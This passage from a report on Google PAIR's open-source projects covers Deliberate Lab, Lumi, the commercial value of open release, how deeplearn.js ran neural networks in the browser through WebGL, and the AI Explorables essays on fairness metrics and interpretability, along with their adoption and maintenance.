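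*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with putting models into live conversations. At first, the models answered almost every message, so the team made each one decide whether to respond before writing a reply. Faster models dominated the chat until the team added typing delays. Models also made puns and used emojis in response to participants' animal names, such as "Anonymous Bear", so the default instructions now tell them to ignore the names. Without these changes, researchers could have mistaken quirks of the setup for the effects of an AI mediator.

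Google opened a hosted version to approved applicants in October 2024. Over 12 months, 88 experimenter accounts from universities, companies and other organizations created 597 experiments, and the system logged 9,195 participant entries. Many of the experiments were trials of the setup. Of the 222 created in the last six months, 74% had no participants.

Some studies were substantial, though. For a study of gender and leadership, researchers from an academic psychology laboratory recruited 1,000 people and divided them into 250 groups of four, which discussed a survival problem and elected a leader. In half the groups, members could see one another's gender, while in the rest they had animal names. One of the researchers, who had little coding experience, estimated that building the experiment elsewhere would have taken at least two to three months. An economics student used the platform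 to study 300 people who bargained in groups of three, each with a private AI assistant, but had to program a custom stage for the task.

These are better evidence of outside use than PAIR has for LIT or LLM Comparator. Yet Deliberate Lab had only 69 GitHub stars on 4 March 2026, while LLM Comparator had 521, probably because most experimenters used the free hosted website and didn't need to visit the repository.

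At least two institutions run private copies of the platform, mainly to test models that it does not otherwise support. An outside contributor added a connection to Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Prolific's *How Google DeepMind is advancing multi-party AI research with Deliberate Lab* quotes Qian on unexpected uses after the open release, including experiments with no AI. Prolific recruits paid participants for such studies, so it has an interest in promoting the platform.

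Research with *Deliberate Lab* has continued with *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which describes two studies where language models guided groups through decisions about charity funding. PAIR has also kept developing the software, and its repository had 3,457 commits by March 2026.

### Lumi

Lumi, which PAIR began publishing in July 2025, helps people read research papers on arXiv, a free online archive. It summarizes a paper at several levels of detail, answers questions about passages the reader highlights, and explains figures. According to PAIR's *Welcome to Lumi*, it can process only papers under Creative Commons licenses, which permit sharing.

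LIT encourages users to be skeptical of a model and gives them ways to check it. Lumi readers rely on a model to explain someone else's work, so a mistaken summary could mislead those who do not go back to the paper. Lumi may still reach people whom LIT does not, since its readers need neither a model nor a dataset of their own.

The page for Google DeepMind's *Lumi* (2025) describes it as a research project designed and built by Ellen Jiang, Vivian Tsai and Nada Hussein. Its GitHub repository had 204 stars in August 2026.

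### The commercial value of open release

Free software can help a company sell related services. People who learn a tool on Google Cloud may later pay to run other work there, and a free evaluation tool can make Google's models more attractive to developers.

LIT gives some support to this argument. Version 0.4 added support for notebooks on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine learning service. Version 1.3 came with a tutorial for running LIT on Cloud Run, another Google service, and let users examine Google's Gemini models.

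LIT does not require people to become Google customers. PAIR writes that it wants the tool to be "an open platform, not a walled garden", and the design largely fits that aim. LIT works with PyTorch, Llama and Mistral, and a developer can analyze a Llama model on their own computer without paying Google. Version 1.3 also supplied container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs, so that users could run LIT with the hosting company of their choice. Google still has an advantage because the detailed instructions are for its own cloud, and busy users often follow the instructions they are given.

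LLM Comparator promotes Google's products more directly. Its main demo compares two versions of Gemma, and the notebook Google recommends runs the evaluation through Vertex AI. Users can still upload answers and scores from any company's models.

The newer tools depend more on Google's infrastructure. Deliberate Lab accepts models from OpenAI and many others, but it stores its data and runs its server code on Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. An institution that wanted to leave Google would have to rewrite much of that code. Lumi also uses Firebase, and Ecosyste.ms lists "gemini-api" among Lumi's topics. The Apache License lets anyone replace these parts, but a psychology lab that chose Deliberate Lab to avoid programming is unlikely to do so.

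Google could therefore benefit from all four releases, most clearly where its own services are the default or are difficult to replace. Determining whether it has made money from them would require figures on how many users went on to pay for Google's services. The public also benefits, despite the commercial motive. For example, the psychology laboratory ran its election study, which Google hosted, without writing any code.

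## deeplearn.js and the AI Explorables: machine learning in the browser

Most of PAIR's analysis tools are useful only to people who already have a model or a dataset. In 2017 the group also began working on software that runs machine learning in a web page. People can use such a page without installing anything, writing code or owning special hardware, so this work came closest to addressing PAIR's question about "everyday users".

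*Harness the Power of Machine Learning in Your Browser with Deeplearn.js* (Thorat and Smilkov, 2017) announced the first release of deeplearn.js on 11 August, a month after PAIR's launch. deeplearn.js was a library for training and running neural networks in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. According to InfoQ (2018), it grew out of the success of TensorFlow Playground. Thorat and Smilkov wanted "to open machine learning up to as many people as possible". Visitors to their demo site could train a network to recognize photos or handwritten digits without writing code, though building such a page still required programming.

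TechCentral.ie's *Google's Deeplearn.js brings machine learning to the browser* (2017) reported that the first version of deeplearn.js worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer. PAIR presented the library at New York University and asked for contributors, according to NYU Tisch's *Google's People + AI Research Initiative Presents deeplearn.js*.

### How it used the graphics chip

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds large grids of numbers. A computer's graphics chip (GPU) can do many of these calculations at once, but for security reasons browsers don't give web pages direct access to it. Earlier browser libraries either ran slowly in plain JavaScript or, like TensorFire, used the GPU only to run already-trained networks.

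Browsers do let pages draw on the GPU, through an interface called WebGL. deeplearn.js used WebGL to disguise arithmetic as drawing. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2019), in *TensorFlow.js*, a paper on the library's successor, explain the method:

1. The library stores each grid of numbers as an image, with one number in the color value of each pixel.
2. It asks the GPU to draw a new image with one pixel for each number in the answer.
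3. For every pixel, the GPU runs a short program called a fragment shader. In a game, the shader would work out the pixel's color. Here it looks up the input numbers and calculates a result. To add two grids, it reads the number at the same position in each and writes their sum.
4. The finished image becomes the input to the next calculation, or the library reads it back as ordinary numbers.

Training works the same way, because the step that calculates how to adjust each of the network's weights is also arithmetic on grids.

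On a 2014 laptop, a small image model took 3,426 milliseconds to process one picture in plain JavaScript and 49 milliseconds through WebGL. On a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, it took 5 milliseconds. WebGL was still three to ten times slower than CUDA, the GPU software that machine learning programs normally use outside the browser.

By 2018 the library could run on 99% of desktop computers but only 52% of Android devices. Smilkov and colleagues attributed the gap to older Android devices without a GPU. Most people could therefore use the library in a browser without special hardware, but many with old phones could not.

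### From PAIR to TensorFlow

On 30 March 2018, *Introducing TensorFlow.js* (Gordon and Robinson, 2018) announced a larger set of JavaScript tools under Google's TensorFlow project. deeplearn.js became its lower layer, TensorFlow.js Core, and the repository moved from PAIR-code to TensorFlow's own account. PAIR-code kept deeplearnjs-legacy-loader, a deprecated program for importing TensorFlow models into the old library.

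The larger project made the library easier to use. It added ready-made network layers, a converter for models built in Python, and a version for servers. It also included trained models that a web developer could use without handling grids of numbers. One of them, PoseNet, takes a photo of a person and returns the positions of named body parts, such as the nose.

The 2019 paper still had Smilkov and Thorat as lead authors, and PAIR's founders were among their co-authors. In the foreword to *Deep Learning with JavaScript* (Manning), the library's creators credit its present form to three colleagues who had worked on the Python version of TensorFlow.

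The paper also describes early uses in teaching. Teachable Machine, a website where visitors train an image classifier with their webcam and no code, had more than 450,000 unique visits, though that figure doesn't measure what visitors learned. Hal Abelson, one of PAIR's first visiting professors, used TensorFlow.js in an MIT course. A team at New York University found that installation problems were the first barrier for beginners, then built ml5, a simpler library for artists and students, on top of TensorFlow.js. Their finding supports PAIR's decision to build for the browser.

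### Adoption and maintenance

TensorFlow.js had more than 300,000 downloads in roughly its first year, according to a TensorFlow product manager cited in TechTarget's *TensorFlow.js brings machine learning to JavaScript*. By April 2026, the package had 1,296,221 downloads in a single month and 8,947 dependent code repositories, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@tensorflow/tfjs*. Automated systems inflate the download count, as they do for the What-If Tool's plugin, but the number of dependent repositories suggests that many programmers chose to build on the library. Star History's *tensorflow/tfjs* lists about 19,200 stars on 7 November 2026, more than PAIR-code's six most popular repositories had combined in August.

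Maintenance has slowed sharply. Ecosyste.ms lists 14 new versions in 2023 and seven in 2024, the last of which was 4.22.0 on 21 October. It was still the latest version at the end of May 2026, although a test version of its successor existed. The most recent code change listed on GitStar is from 17 April 2026.

In July 2026 Google released another browser library, LiteRT.js, and called it an "evolution from TensorFlow.js" for models in one of Google's own file formats. In Google's tests, LiteRT.js ran models up to three times as fast as other browser software. Virtualization Review's *Google Pushes AI Inference Out of the Cloud and Into the Browser* (2026) notes that large models can still exceed the browser's memory. Google did not announce an end to TensorFlow.js. Google's *LiteRT for Web with LiteRT.js* presents the new library as a way to run trained models in commercial web applications,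 while sites like Teachable Machine need to train models in the browser.

Moving to a product team gave deeplearn.js more than six years of releases and helped it attract 384 contributors, far more than any PAIR-code project discussed so far (LIT has 38). Some of that growth would probably have come anyway, because JavaScript has so many programmers. Development of TensorFlow.js eventually slowed, but only after thousands of other projects had come to rely on it, and Facets never had that kind of support from a product team.

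### The AI Explorables

Adam Pearce, a data visualization engineer at PAIR, launched the group's interactive essays, the AI Explorables, on 7 May 2020. In *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations*, Pearce (2020) argued that people who have not studied AI still need to ask critical questions about it, but research results appear in "dense papers filled with formulas". The essays were "specifically geared toward non-experts".

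*Measuring Fairness*, one of the first two AI Explorables, is about an imaginary medical test. The reader sees a crowd of small figures, some sick and some well, and moves a slider to set how aggressively the test diagnoses the disease.

Suppose 50 of 100 people are sick, and the test flags 40 of them along with 10 well people. Its recall, the share of sick people who test positive, is 80%. Its precision, the share of positive results that are correct, is also 80%. If the reader lowers the threshold for a diagnosis, the test might flag 48 sick people and 24 well ones. Recall rises to 96%, but precision falls to 67%. The lower threshold makes sense if a cheap follow-up test can catch the false alarms, and the higher one if treatment is scarce.

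The essay then divides the crowd into children and adults and makes the disease more common among children. The table continues the example with 100 people in each group. It uses the original threshold for the children and three possible tests for the adults.

| | Children | Adults, same test | Adults, higher threshold | Adults, more accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick / well | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
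| Sick people flagged | 40 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Well people flagged | 10 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Well people wrongly flagged | 20% | 20% | 4% | 5% |

With the same test, a sick adult is as likely as a sick child to get a diagnosis, but a positive result is less reliable for an adult because there are more well adults to flag by mistake. A higher threshold for adults corrects the difference in reliability, but the test then misses 40% of sick adults, compared with 20% of sick children.

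The main text of the essay presents this conflict as inevitable whenever the illness rates differ and the test is imperfect. A footnote correctly qualifies the claim. Recall and precision can both match if the designer controls the test's exact error rates in each group, as in the last column. What cannot also match is the share of well people the test wrongly flags, because the other numbers determine it:

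false alarm rate = recall × (sick ÷ well) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

If recall and precision are the same in both groups, the false alarm rate must be proportional to the ratio of sick to well people. That ratio is 1 for the children and 0.25 for the adults, so the children's false alarm rate is four times as high. A useful test can avoid this difference only if it never raises a false alarm. A reader who skips the footnote will get a stronger claim than the mathematics supports, but the essay's practical advice to decide which errors matter most in the situation at hand still holds.

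The other launch essay, *Hidden Bias*, uses simulated data to predict students' college grades. If a sexist college culture gave women lower grades in the past, a model trained on those grades will predict lower grades for women even after the culture improves. Removing gender from the data may not help, since the model can infer it from other details.

Sometimes the sensitive information makes a model fairer. In another example, an interviewer underrates students from poor families, but their college grades don't depend on family income. A model that knows each student's family income can learn to correct the interviewer's bias.

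### A more technical readership

The early essays covered questions that affect the public, such as fairness and privacy. The three newest are about the internal workings of models. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly starts to get new examples right. Pearce and Ghandeharioun (2023) also posted the essay to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, under the title *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*. They pointed to its explanation of how a small network solves modular addition, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

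*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) describes Patchscopes, a method of copying a language model's internal values from one prompt into another. The researchers give a model the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" and record its internal values for "Wales" at each of its 40 layers. They then insert those values into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what they represent. The descriptions show that the model usually identifies the person or thing a name refers to within the first half of its layers.

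Their essay reviews how language models work for beginners, but it also includes a formal definition in mathematical notation and a list of open research problems. It compares Patchscopes with probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to read the model's internal values. Patchscopes did better in the early layers on seven of eight tasks, while probing did better in some later layers on four. This comparison is mainly of interest to researchers. Hussein and colleagues invite readers to contribute on GitHub.

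The newest of the 15 essays, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* by Hussein, Raval and colleagues, appeared in October 2025. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates a model's internal values into features that are easier to name. Readers can search a map of 16,384 features and see how strengthening one, such as "cats", changes the model's answers. The demonstrations are easy to use, but a newcomer would need more patience with this essay than with *Measuring Fairness*. PAIR's audience for the series seems to have shifted from the general public toward students and researchers.

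### Reuse and evidence of learning

The code for the essays is in the PAIR-code repository ai-explorables, which had 65 stars and 18 forks on 2 December 2025. As with Deliberate Lab, these figures are a poor measure of use, because people read the essays on PAIR's website.

GitHub labels the repository Apache-2.0, but that license may not cover everything in the essays. The silhouettes in *Measuring Fairness*, for example, come from Wee People, a set by the news organization ProPublica. Anyone republishing the essay should check the terms for those images separately.

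At least one person has reused the essays in a project on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and demos. The project contains copies of the series' news feed, *Explorable AI*, and the *Hidden Bias* page. A German online learning platform offers teachers a course called *AI Explorables for Schools* (KI-Campus), built around short browser games. The similar name does not mean that the course uses PAIR's essays.

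In the launch post, Pearce expressed the belief that the essays would make the conversation about machine learning more inclusive, but reported no results from readers. A controlled study could test whether the essays improve understanding by giving some people the interactive version of *Measuring Fairness* and others the same explanation with still pictures, then asking both groups to apply the idea to a new case. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, built a comparable teaching module with six interactive parts for business students at the University of Utah. Their project shows that other educators see promise in the format, but it did not test PAIR's essays.
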